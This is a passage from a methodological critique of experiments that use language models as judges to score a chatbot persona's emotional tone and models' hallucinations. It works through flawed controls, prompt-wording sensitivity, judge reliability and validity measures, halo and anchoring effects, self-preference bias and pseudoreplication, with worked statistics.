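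Only the control that Sato kept gives a significant result, and only with a one-tailed test (the two-tailed p-value is about 0.056). The three controls also differ from one another by up to 0.32 points, more than the 0.26 to 0.28 points between the emotional prompt and the two controls he omitted. The prompt labelled "Dry Logical" scored higher than the control he kept, which should not have happened if the tone of the prompt determined the score.

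Each average comes from five ratings of a single response, so the differences between the controls could as easily be due to chance as to their wording. An experimenter with only one control would not have seen these differences.

Sato may have had a good reason to keep this wording. It asks a clearly technical question and, judging by the labels of the other two, v1 and v3, was perhaps the second of three drafts. But choosing a control after seeing the scores makes a false positive more likely. If an emotional prompt had no effect, and experimenters compared it with three controls but reported only the best result, up to about 14% of such studies would find a significant difference, instead of 5%.

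For the revised version, Sato collected two more responses to each of the three prompts he kept. The gap between the fused prompt and the control then grew from 0.58 to 1.32 points, mostly because of one control response with an average of 4.94. Without that response, the gap would be 0.74. He published no further responses to the omitted wordings, so we don't know whether their gaps would have grown or disappeared.

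### Crossing tone with fusion

The first version also makes a better comparison possible. Four of its prompts combine emotional or logical wording with fused or separate ideas, which is called a crossed or 2×2 design. These are GPT-4o's average Tsun-Dere scores:

| | Fused | Separate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 7.24 | 7.48 | 7.36 |
| Logical | 6.98 | 6.98 | 6.98 |
| Average | 7.11 | 7.23 | |

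A crossed design lets an experimenter estimate the effect of each feature while averaging over the other. The calculation from Sato's averages is:

effect of emotional wording = 7.36 − 6.98 = 0.38

effect of fusion = 7.11 − 7.23 = −0.12

interaction = (7.24 − 6.98) − (7.48 − 6.98) = −0.24

The interaction shows whether the effect of one feature depends on the other. Here, emotional wording raised the score by 0.26 points when the ideas were fused and by 0.50 when they were separate. Sato's theory would predict that fusion raises the score, perhaps more in emotional prompts, but the fusion effect and the interaction were both negative.

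These numbers are weak evidence because each cell contains only one response. In the revised version, three responses to the same emotional fused prompt had average scores of 7.24, 7.76 and 7.22. That spread of 0.54 points is larger than any of the three effects.

The four prompts are still useful because their tasks are more alike than those in Sato's main comparison. The logical fused prompt asks how to maximise the "perceptual and cognitive impact" of a craft piece, so, like the emotional one, it is about the effect on a viewer. The gap between these two prompts is 0.26 points, compared with 0.58 when the control asks about technical factors. We would expect a smaller gap if the task accounted for part of the original difference, but with one response per prompt, it could easily be due to chance.

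The two separate prompts are also fairly well matched. Both ask for an explanation of each subject and mention the user's mother, so mentioning her can't explain the 0.50-point gap between them. The emotional wording might explain it, but the subjects also differ slightly. In the logical version, the mother is interested in regional techniques for glazing Japanese ceramics, a much narrower subject than the emotional meaning of crafts.

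### Did the tarot prompt simply ask for speculation?

The difference in task is an even more serious problem in the hallucination study. The task in the fused tarot prompt is to produce a new theory, and in the separate one it is to produce an analysis. The scoring prompt has o3 look for "speculative reasoning" and "unwarranted concept connections". A model that follows the fused prompt will almost inevitably produce both.

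*AlienBench* shows how strongly a direct request can affect a score. One of its prompts asked for a creature as different from any Earth creature as possible. The models' average scores ranged from 2.16 to 6.88 with the basic prompt and from 8.68 to 9.87 with this one. The higher scores are not evidence that the request destabilised the models, since they did what it asked.

Sato has some evidence against a simple version of the objection. His coherent-fusion prompt scored low, so he concludes that fusion causes hallucination only when the ideas are incompatible. But that prompt differs from the fused tarot prompt in another way besides the compatibility of the ideas.

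| Prompt | Fuses two ideas | Includes tarot | Asks for a new theory | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarot, fused | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.07–8.20 |
| Tarot, separate | No | Yes | No | 2.40–3.40 |
| Tilings and crafts | Yes | No | No | 2.00–2.70 |

Only the fused tarot prompt asks the model to invent a theory, so the low scores don't show that incompatible ideas are the cause. A model that speculates only when asked would produce the same pattern.

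Two further prompts could help distinguish between the explanations. The first would keep the incompatible ideas but use the question from the coherent-fusion prompt: "I am evaluating predictions that fuse the periodic table with tarot divination. What are the primary technical factors that influence the results?" The second would be a request for a new theory about compatible ideas: "I want to develop a scientific theory of beauty by fusing aperiodic tilings with traditional crafts. Where should I start building the theoretical framework?" If Sato is right, the first should score high and the second low. If the models are just complying, the reverse should happen. If both score high, both explanations would be partly correct.

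Compliance doesn't explain the differences between models, because all six received the same fused prompt. The comparison between models is therefore better controlled than the comparison between prompts, and it gives some evidence of how each model handles a dubious request.

An experimenter could test this by adding "If this can't work, please tell me" to the fused prompt. If DeepSeek-R1 then explained the problem, its original score would reflect willingness to go along with the prompt. If it still presented the scheme as a working method, that would support Sato's suggestion that models fail to judge whether two ideas belong together.

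### How much can wording alone change a score?

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can get different answers because of their exact wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which changes as small as adding whitespace or a polite phrase altered models' answers. It also reports that larger models are less sensitive to such changes.

The results of *AlienBench* suggest that this robustness has limits. Its basic prompt is "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five alternative prompts and collected ten responses to each from every model. One alternative begins "Picture an organism" and replaces the alien planet with "a planet other than Earth". The table shows the average scores of four models, including the one whose score changed most.

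| Target model | Basic prompt | "Picture an organism" | Lowest and highest of all six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 6.57 | 3.80–6.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 4.10 | 2.13–5.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 5.40 | 3.20–5.40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.54 | 7.63 | 3.47–7.63 |

The "organism" version raised the scores of all ten models, by 2.4 points on average, possibly because "organism" includes plants and microbes, while "creature" suggests an animal. If so, the new wording changed the task slightly, although few people would notice. Another version, "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet", changed the average by only about 0.2 points.

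These scores measure biological novelty, so we can't assume that scores for emotional tone would change by the same amount. Still, they show that wording an experimenter would consider equivalent can change a score by one or two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Sato's differences in tone were about that size or smaller.

Other behaviour is more stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether they would deal first with a living being or with an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of these questions, with instructions to keep every physical detail, both options and their order. Of these rewrites, 262 passed checks for the same meaning, the same constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers read 50 rewritten questions and found no change of meaning. None of the four target models showed a statistically reliable change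 in how often it put the living being first.

The strict checks may explain the difference from *AlienBench*, where a reworded prompt could change the category the model had to imagine. The type of answer may matter too, because a choice between two options gives a model less freedom than a description of several hundred words. Sato's tone study used long, open-ended responses.

The wording of the scoring prompt can affect the result even if the responses stay the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two scoring models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two answers. Each model judged ten questions 20 times with each set. In 5 of the 20 model-question pairs, the answer that won most often changed with the instructions.

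No particular wording seems to guarantee a reliable scoring prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 scoring prompts on six aspects of their wording, including length and how they set out the criteria. No choice on any of the six consistently made different scoring models agree more. An experimenter therefore has to try several scoring prompts and check whether the difference between conditions remains.

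### Designing better controls

The most useful change to the tone study would be to vary the emotional wording and the task independently. The experimenter could write two openings, "I am combining aperiodic tilings with traditional crafts" and "I have fallen in love with combining aperiodic tilings with traditional crafts". Following each with either "What technical factors affect the result?" or "How do such pieces affect the people who see them?" would give four prompts. If the model merely echoes the user's tone, the second opening will raise the score whichever question follows. If the task matters more, the second question will raise it after both openings. Keeping the final question constant, as Berg and colleagues did in their study of self-reports, removes the effect of the task but can't show how large it was.

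Each of the four prompts should exist in many versions. The reason is easiest to see from the standard error, which is the typical error of an average:

standard error = √(w²/k + r²/(k × n))

Here k is the number of wordings, n is the number of responses to each, w is the standard deviation between wordings and r is the standard deviation between responses to the same wording. Suppose w is 1 and r is 1.5, which is roughly what the *AlienBench* scores for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest. With 30 responses to a single wording, the standard error is about 1.04. With the same 30 responses spread evenly over ten wordings, it is about 0.42. Collecting more responses to the single wording would hardly help, because the standard error could never fall below 1.

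The experimenter should write and check the versions of the prompt before seeing any scores, and publish the results for all of them. Otherwise, a larger set of prompts gives the experimenter more chances to pick a favourable one.

To control for the persona, the experimenter could send the same prompts to the underlying model with neutral standing instructions. Running both the neutral version and Monday would be better, because it would show whether the persona only raises all the scores or also changes the difference between prompts. It would also give the scoring model examples of Monday's usual tone as a baseline.

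A manipulation check tests whether the conditions differed as intended. For emotional wording, people who don't know the hypothesis could rate how emotional each prompt is. For fusion, Sato's request that Monday compare the two emotional prompts served as this check, and Monday distinguished them correctly.

That check covered only the prompts. Monday's printed response to the separate prompt covers tilings and crafts one after the other, as requested, but it also compares how they use repetition and includes the claim that mother and child "both worship pattern". GPT-4o's evaluation calls the comparison a "metaphorical bridge". So the response contains some of the blending the separate prompt was meant to prevent. Counting how many responses in each condition connect the two ideas would have shown whether the conditions differed enough to test fusion.

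## How reliable and how valid are the scores a second model gives?

GPT-4o rated one of the control responses in the tone study five times with the same scoring prompt, and its Tsun-Dere scores were 3.7, 3.2, 8.4, 5.7 and 3.7. The highest and lowest are 5.2 points apart, about four times the average gap between the emotional fused prompt and the control. The Tone Phase scores were 3, 2.5, 8, 5 and 3, which fall into three different bands of that scale. If Sato had rated each response only once, this one could have ranked as the coldest in the study or as one of the warmest.

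It was an extreme case, since GPT-4o's five ratings of each of the other eight responses never differed by more than 1.6 points. But even steady ratings would not show that GPT-4o was measuring warmth. A scoring model that simply counted exclamation marks and reported the total as its warmth score would give a text the same score every time, and a second model that did the same would agree with it perfectly. Neither model's scores would have any validity, because the number of exclamation marks is not a measure of warmth.

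### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of how closely ratings agree. It works for repeated ratings by one model as well as for ratings by different models or people:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same response, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha is 1 if repeated ratings always match, and 0 if two ratings of the same response are, on average, no closer than two ratings picked at random. The table shows two invented sets of three responses, with each response rated twice.

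| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Dₒ | Dₑ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different responses | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 6 | 1.67 | 9.13 | 0.82 |
| Similar responses | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 7, 5 | 1.67 | 1.40 | −0.19 |

In the first row, the squared differences between the two ratings of each response are 1, 0 and 4, so Dₒ is 5/3. The six ratings form 15 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 137, so Dₑ is 137/15. The disagreements in the second row are just as large, but the responses differ so little from one another that alpha falls below zero. By convention, researchers treat an alpha of 0.8 as good agreement and about 0.67 as the minimum acceptable.

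Alpha, calculated from Sato's raw data, is 0.43 for GPT-4o's 45 Tsun-Dere scores. It is still only 0.38 without the erratic control response, because the other eight responses scored so much alike that small fluctuations matter. In Sato's hallucination study, o3's ratings of 15 responses to the fused tarot prompt, from five of the target models, have an alpha of 0.78. o3 was therefore much better than GPT-4o at telling responses apart, partly because the responses it scored differed more.

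### Do repeated ratings agree?

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models rate the same material three times with unchanged prompts and settings. Their tests included MT-Bench, in which the rater reads two chatbots' answers to the same user and picks the better one or declares a tie, and SummaC, in which the rater decides whether a summary is consistent with its source.

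| Scoring model | Alpha on MT-Bench | Alpha on SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three MT-Bench runs only 61.3% of the time. Consistency also depended on which quality the models were rating. On a third test, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were quite consistent when rating a summary's coherence but very inconsistent when rating its fluency.

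Other scoring models have been much steadier. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, tested GPT-4o mini on four measures that run from 0 to 1. The model rated 200 texts per task ten times at a temperature of 0. The average scores hardly changed, with 95% confidence intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

However, those intervals describe averages over many texts. For a single text, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.043 to 0.054, or about half a point on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings of the eight steadier responses in the tone study varied similarly, by about 0.4 points. Sato averaged only three responses per prompt, which reduces this variation much less than averaging over 200 texts.

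The largest of these studies also found good repeatability. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays at least three times each. The material was 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's university entrance exam and 1,400 English essays from an older grading competition. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, although the evidence for that order of events comes from the author's own records. The study measures repeatability by dependability:

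φ(k) = V / (V + R/k)

The coefficient φ is V / (V + R/k), where V is the variance between essays, R is the variance between repeated ratings of the same essay, and k is the number of ratings averaged. With the study's overall figures for the Portuguese essays, φ is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88 for one rating and 0.97 for the average of five. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with one rating, and the other three needed two.

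The essays probably differed in quality far more than Monday's responses differed in warmth, so a high figure was easier to reach for the essays. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 for the main ratings, and a comparison with ratings at 0 suggested that this setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the model.

Lowering the temperature could make the scores more repeatable, but it would mainly hide the problem. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o might have rated the erratic control response 3.7 every time, and nobody would have known that 8.4 was also possible. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off random sampling also makes the ratings less accurate, but their evidence is thin, since accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Taking the majority verdict of three runs made more difference, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

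### Do different scoring models agree?

Dalerci and colleagues also gave the same 200 texts per measure to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. Alpha between the three models ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. The scores for a single text varied two to four times as much between models as between repeated runs of one model.

The models disagreed partly because they applied different standards. GPT-4o mini gave 90% of the texts the lowest score for faithfulness, which is how well an answer sticks to its source. It marked an answer down unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, whereas Llama accepted a reasonable inference. But the models also ranked the texts differently, so adjusting for strictness would not make their scores agree.

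Strictness varied even more among the models that graded essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation doesn't change if a rater takes 200 points off every essay, so it can't detect this kind of error. In the English set, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

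If a scoring model is equally strict with every text, the error cancels out when two prompts are compared. It doesn't cancel out if the model is stricter with some texts than with others. Sunkavalli checked for this in the four sets of English essays. In two sets, the models narrowed the range of scores by rating weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. One set showed no such pattern, and another showed the reverse. A scoring model can therefore understate or exaggerate the difference between two conditions.

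In the tone study, judging by the labels in Sato's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the first response to each prompt, which GPT-4o had also rated. The fused response scored 0.58 points above the control on the Tsun-Dere scale with GPT-4o and 2.36 points above it with Gemini. Both differences are in the same direction, but Gemini's is about four times as large. Gemini was not very consistent either, since its ratings of the control response were 7, 5.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 2.5.

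### Do the scores match human judgment?

The sharpest contrast between repeatability and validity comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a small study of two scoring models that run on an ordinary computer. Tiwari collected 300 responses from GPT-2, a very small and old language model. Nine people rated each response from 0 to 100, and each scoring model rated it three times with the same instructions.

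| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Correlation for writing tasks only | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama scored more consistently than the other model, but its scores were further from the human ratings. The two models' scores also correlated more closely with each other (0.53) than with the human scores, so agreement between two scoring models does not prove that either is right.

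These figures may not apply to stronger scorers or better texts. Tiwari does not state the temperature, and a setting near 0 would by itself explain much of the consistency. The human raters also agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs.

People usually agree much less about open-ended text. Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of only 0.48 between human raters on MT-Bench. Qwen3 agreed with the humans nearly as well as they agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.43. Expert raters of news summaries had an alpha of 0.80 for factual consistency, but 0.40 for relevance.

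Noise in either set of ratings limits how high the correlation between them can be:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model × reliability of humans)

If a single tone rating from GPT-4o has a reliability of 0.43, roughly its alpha in Sato's data, and the human average has a reliability of 0.70, their observed correlation would be only √(0.43 × 0.70) ≈ 0.55 even if both measured exactly the same warmth. Averaging five ratings from GPT-4o would raise its reliability to about 0.79 and the limit on the observed correlation to 0.74, but would not change the true correlation. In the essay study, for example, the models' scores were highly repeatable, but the most accurate model came closer to a trained rater than a second trained rater did on only one of the four English sets.

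### The tone study's scoring prompt, line by line

Neither of Sato's studies compared the scores with human ratings, so readers have to judge the scores' validity mainly from the scoring prompts and the resulting ratings. Almost every part of the tone study's scoring prompt has problems.

The scoring prompt begins by defining the Tsun-Dere score as the warmth "that emerges over the course" of a response, so the scoring model is given the change to expect before it reads the text. In all three ratings that Sato prints, GPT-4o describes a movement from Tsun to Dere, even in the control, a list of technical factors. The prompt allows for a response with no shift by asking for a Phase Shift Point only "if applicable", but GPT-4o found one each time.

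The next two items are the scores. Language models generate text in order, so GPT-4o gave both scores before it listed any evidence. The quotations and interpretation that follow can only justify scores already given. Asking for the evidence first would let the model use it when scoring.

The instructions for the Tsun-Dere score also describe several different quantities, including how strong the emotional shift is, how affectionate the tone becomes, and how it compares with a "default system tone". A reply that is tender throughout would score low on emotional shift but high on affection. The prompt never shows the default tone, and its last item introduces another standard, a "neutral or default response". Monday's teasing is unusually personal compared with an ordinary chatbot's replies, but normal for Monday. GPT-4o may have switched between these standards from one run to the next, which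 could explain why the same text received both 3.2 and 8.4.

Asking for two overlapping scores in a single reply risks a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences both ratings. Across GPT-4o's 45 ratings, Tone Phase and Tsun-Dere have a correlation of 0.91, or 0.80 without the erratic control response. Real differences between the texts could explain some of this correlation, but they can't explain why the control response's two scores moved together across five runs on the same text. Its Tsun-Dere score was 0.7 points above its Tone Phase score in four of those runs and 0.4 above in the other.

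The essay study tested whether giving each mark in a separate session reduces halo. Each Portuguese essay received five marks, for skills such as grammar and argument. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so Sunkavalli removed the part of the correlation between marks that overall quality explains and measured what remained. For six of the cheaper models, the typical remaining correlation was 0.31 when one reply contained all five marks and 0.16 when the model gave each mark in a separate session. This was an exploratory test on 125 essays, and one of the six models did not improve.

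Human raters also show halo. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models showed somewhat more of it than trained raters, but it compared marks for Portuguese essays with marks for English ones. When the models and the human raters marked the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two humans.

In the third item of the prompt, Sato asks GPT-4o for phrases that indicate affection, personal investment or warmth, but not for phrases that indicate coldness or detachment, so GPT-4o collected evidence only of warmth. This could exaggerate the difference between conditions, because it is hard to answer the question about people's feelings without using warm phrases.

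The prompt allows the scoring model, near the end, to be "humorous and self-aware", and GPT-4o's ratings then sound much like Monday. In one rating, GPT-4o describes a response as having "a Tsun shell with a Dere nougat center" and offers to make the robot cry. A scoring model that jokes along may be more likely to read sarcasm as affection, but only a comparison with a plainer prompt could show this.

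The last line is a request for a one-sentence summary, with a sample answer, a "classic Tsun-to-Dere jump from logical resistance to warm enthusiasm (score: 8.2)". People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. GPT-4o never gave a score of exactly 8.2, but it did copy the example's form. None of its 45 Tsun-Dere scores is a whole number, while 38 of its 45 Tone Phase scores are. Its summaries also resemble the sample sentence, as in "a slow-burn Tsun-to-Dere transition". It is unknown whether the example also raised the scores, because every rating used it. If it did, it probably raised the control scores most, since they were furthest below 8.2, and so made the difference between the prompts look smaller.

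The structure of a scoring prompt can change the scores. When Sunkavalli replaced the five marks per essay with a single overall mark, the average scores shifted by different amounts for different models, in some cases by more than half the standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the instructions considerably changed how the models ranked by strictness on the English essays, but hardly changed the ranking on the Portuguese ones.

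### One scale for errors and speculation

The scoring prompt for the hallucination study is shorter and more neutral, and o3's ratings were more repeatable. The prompt's main fault is its scale, which runs from "entirely factual and grounded" to "pure hallucination or speculation" and so mixes two qualities, falsehood and speculation. For example, "Hydrogen has two protons" is a false claim stated as fact, while "One could picture hydrogen as the Fool" is speculation that makes no false claim. A response full of openly labelled comparisons like the second example could score higher for hallucination than one with a serious error in chemistry.

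o3 must also justify every rating with examples, which may lead it to find fault even with a sound answer. In 100 ratings of responses to the separate tarot prompt and the coherent-fusion prompt, it never gave a 0 or a 1, so the scale in practice began at 2, Sato's baseline.

A reader can also check the scores' validity by verifying the scoring model's justifications. At least two of the justifications that Sato prints are wrong. DeepSeek's response claimed a link between aqua regia and the Star card in tarot, and one of o3's objections was that chemists discovered aqua regia long after the imagery of tarot was fixed. In fact, alchemists were describing the acid by about 1300, more than a century before the earliest known tarot decks. The claimed link may still be baseless, but not for the reason o3 gave.

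The other mistake is in o3's rating of its own response, which described a test with 150 questions in each group. o3 wrote that a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65% "could easily arise from chance". If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

A better scoring prompt would rate factual accuracy and the labelling of speculation separately. The scoring model could first list every checkable claim and mark each as true, false or uncertain, which would give an error rate. In a separate session, it could rate how clearly the response labels speculation as speculation. GPT-4o's tarot response might then get a low error rate and a poor rating for labelling, instead of a single 7 that could reflect either quality.

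### Scoring one's own model family

In the tone study, GPT-4o rated Monday, a persona that ran on GPT-4o. In the hallucination study, o3 rated six models, including itself. Earlier research had reported that models can favour their own output, so both choices of rater look risky.

Dalerci and colleagues tested whether their three scoring models favoured their own texts. Each set of 200 texts included 40 by each scoring model and 80 by other models. After allowing for differences in quality, they found no statistically significant sign of this bias in any of the three. All three, including Mistral Large 3 itself, rated Mistral Large 3's output highest for factual correctness. With only 40 texts per model, the test could have missed a small bias, and it covered summaries and factual questions, not tone.

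All the tone responses came from Monday, so a general scoring bias towards GPT-4o's style would raise the scores in every condition, which reduces the risk to Sato's main comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from another company, also scored the emotional responses higher.

Favouritism by a scorer towards its own responses would matter more for the ranking of models in the hallucination study. On the fused prompt, o3 gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a better average than itself, and on the coherent-fusion prompt it rated its own responses the worst of the five models. It may still have scored its own responses more leniently than another scorer would have.

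To find out, each of two models would have to rate both models' responses. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro had given o3 an average of 5.5 and itself 2.5. The calculation, with o3's actual scores rounded, would be:

(o3's score for o3 − o3's score for Gemini) − (Gemini's score for o3 − Gemini's score for Gemini) = (4.7 − 3.1) − (5.5 − 2.5) = −1.4

High scores are bad on this scale, so a negative result means that the models rated themselves more favourably than they rated each other. The calculation uses only differences, so it isn't affected if one model is stricter overall. It can't show which of the two is biased, but ratings from a third model or from people could.

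### How to repair the measurement

The most important step would be to have people rate the responses without knowing which prompt produced them, as Sato himself recommends. Even with the prompt removed, a response can reveal it. One of Monday's replies begins by accusing the user of trying to "emotionally devastate people with math". Raters should also not know the hypothesis. Several people should rate every response in random order, and the experimenter should calculate how well they agree, as Ono Filho did with the three readers of his interrupted stories.

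Human ratings of a sample can also help correct the scoring model. In the essay study, the models' typical error was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced it to 160, and a correction that also rescaled the scores reduced it to 154. Most of the benefit came from the first ten essays, which reduced the error to 167. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, which such corrections cannot remove.

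Before using a scoring prompt, the experimenter could try it on texts written to test it. For the tone study, these might be one reply that is cold throughout, one that is tender throughout and one that changes halfway. With a working prompt, the tender reply would get a high Tone Phase and a low Tsun-Dere score, and only the reply that changes would get a Phase Shift Point. If the prompt failed this test, the experimenter could remove the humour, the sample answer and the other doubtful lines one at a time, rating the same saved responses again after each change. This would be cheap, since Sunkavalli paid about $460 for more than 110,000 calls to the scoring models.

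A scoring model from a second company is another useful check, because it can reveal an effect that appears only in one scorer's ratings. It should rate every response rather than just one per prompt.

Instead of using a scale, the scoring model can also compare a response with one of Monday's ordinary replies, both unlabelled, and choose the warmer. This supplies the missing default tone and avoids having to define a 6 or a 7. Each pair should appear in both orders, because some models favour the answer in a particular position. Each condition's score is the share of comparisons in which its response is chosen. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on MT-Bench show that such choices can also change from run to run, so each comparison should be repeated.

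Some scoring models answer only yes or no, as in Berg and colleagues' study of reported experience. If people have labelled a sample of the responses, the experimenter can correct the model's overall rate for its typical mistakes. Epidemiologists do the same for imperfect medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model marks "yes", and specificity is the share of other cases that it marks "no". The observed rate consists of correctly identified cases and false alarms:

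observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a scoring model detects abrupt changes of tone within a response with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It flags 40% of responses to the inducing prompt and 30% of responses to the control. Correcting for its error rates gives (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 29% and (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 14%, so the false alarms had made the two conditions look more alike than they were. However, dividing by 0.70 also enlarges the random error, and the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited sample.

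The experimenter has to estimate the scoring model's sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition. Suppose no response in either condition contains an abrupt change, but emotional language makes the scoring model less accurate. If its specificity is 0.9 for control responses and 0.7 for emotional ones, it will wrongly flag 10% of the control responses and 30% of the emotional ones. A correction that used the average specificity for both conditions would still show a difference between them, even though none exists.

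The same issue affects Berg and colleagues' results. Their scoring model evidently identified flat denials, but that is little evidence of its specificity for hedged answers like those of Claude 4 Opus. A labelled sample would need to include enough hedged answers from every condition.

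## How many independent observations does such an experiment contain?

Sato's tests of GPT-4o's tone ratings use 15 scores per prompt, but these come from only three responses, each rated five times. The repeated ratings are evidence of how consistently GPT-4o scores the same text, but they add almost no information about how Monday usually answers.

An experiment like this takes samples at three levels:

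- The experimenter chooses one or more prompts from the many that could represent a condition, such as emotional wording.
- The target model writes one or more responses to each prompt.
- The scoring model rates each response one or more times.

Extra ratings reduce only the error that comes from the scoring model. If one response is unusually warm, five ratings will measure its warmth more precisely, but they still describe only one response. The experimenter needs more responses to find out how much Monday's answers vary, and more prompts to find out how much the wording matters.

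### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists have long had the same problem with field experiments. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes a test of whether maple leaves rot at different rates in one metre and ten metres of lake water. An experimenter fills 16 net bags with leaves, puts eight together at a single spot at each depth, and compares the two groups after a month. A significant difference would show only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The eight bags at each depth are repeated measurements of one location.

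Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment was not repeated or the repeats were not independent. He found it in 48% of the ecological experiments he reviewed that used statistical tests. It is still common. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, found it in 46% of a random sample of animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and examined the offspring.

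Counting repeated measurements as independent can make a p-value much smaller. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times, and tests whether they come from a population with an average of 50. The p-value is 0.00000027 if all 20 measurements are counted as independent, and 0.287 if only the two rats are.

To avoid the mistake, an experimenter has to identify the experimental unit, which *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. In Sato's studies, each fresh session receives one prompt and produces one response, so the response is the unit for a claim about those particular prompts.

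### What a repeated rating is worth

Repeated ratings are not always worthless. Their value depends on how much the responses differ from one another compared with how much the ratings of a single response differ. The intraclass correlation expresses this as a fraction:

ρ = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between responses to the same prompt, and W is the variance between ratings of the same response. If the scoring model gives a response the same score every time, W is 0 and ρ is 1. If all the responses are equally warm and only the ratings vary, ρ is 0.

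Suppose there are n ratings in total, with m ratings of each response. The variance of their average is B/(n/m) + W/n, because there are only n/m responses. For n responses rated once each, it would be (B + W)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the ratings contain as much information about the average as this number of separate responses rated once each:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

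With 15 ratings, five for each of three responses, the effective sample size is 15 if ρ, the correlation between ratings of the same response, is 0, 5 if ρ is 0.5 and 3 if ρ is 1. Repeated ratings therefore add less information when the scoring model is more consistent, because the first rating has already measured the response well.

### The tone study, response by response

The simplest way to avoid pseudoreplication is to average the ratings of each response and run the test on those averages. These are the averages of GPT-4o's Tsun-Dere scores:

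| Prompt | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.66 | 4.94 | 6.68 |
| Emotional, fused | 7.24 | 7.76 | 7.22 |
| Emotional, separate | 7.48 | 7.10 | 7.22 |

For the control and the fused prompt, the Welch t-test is now:

t = (7.41 − 6.09) / √(0.094/3 + 0.998/3) ≈ 2.2

With all 15 ratings, t was 3.3. Using the response averages also reduces the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information there is for estimating the scatter, from about 18 to 2.4, so the same value of t is much weaker evidence. The next table compares the one-tailed p-values from the two methods. The values in the last column come from applying Sato's test to the response averages and are not his own.

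| Comparison | 15 ratings per prompt | 3 response averages per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tsun-Dere, control against fused | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| Tsun-Dere, control against separate | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Tone Phase, control against fused | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Tone Phase, control against separate | 0.013 | 0.054 |

Only one of the four differences still has a p-value below 0.05. For the Tsun-Dere scores of the control and fused responses together, ρ is about 0.27, so each set of 15 ratings carries about as much information as seven independent observations. That is more than the three responses in each set because GPT-4o's ratings were noisy, especially for the erratic control response, and repeating them removed some of the noise. But three responses are too few to estimate ρ well, and the test still relies on only three averages per prompt to estimate how much Monday's responses vary.

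Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings can't be corrected in this way, because it rated a single response to each prompt five times, which is like putting all the leaf bags at one spot. Its significant p-values for the emotional prompts against the control show that those particular responses received different scores, but we can't tell from them whether the prompts differ.

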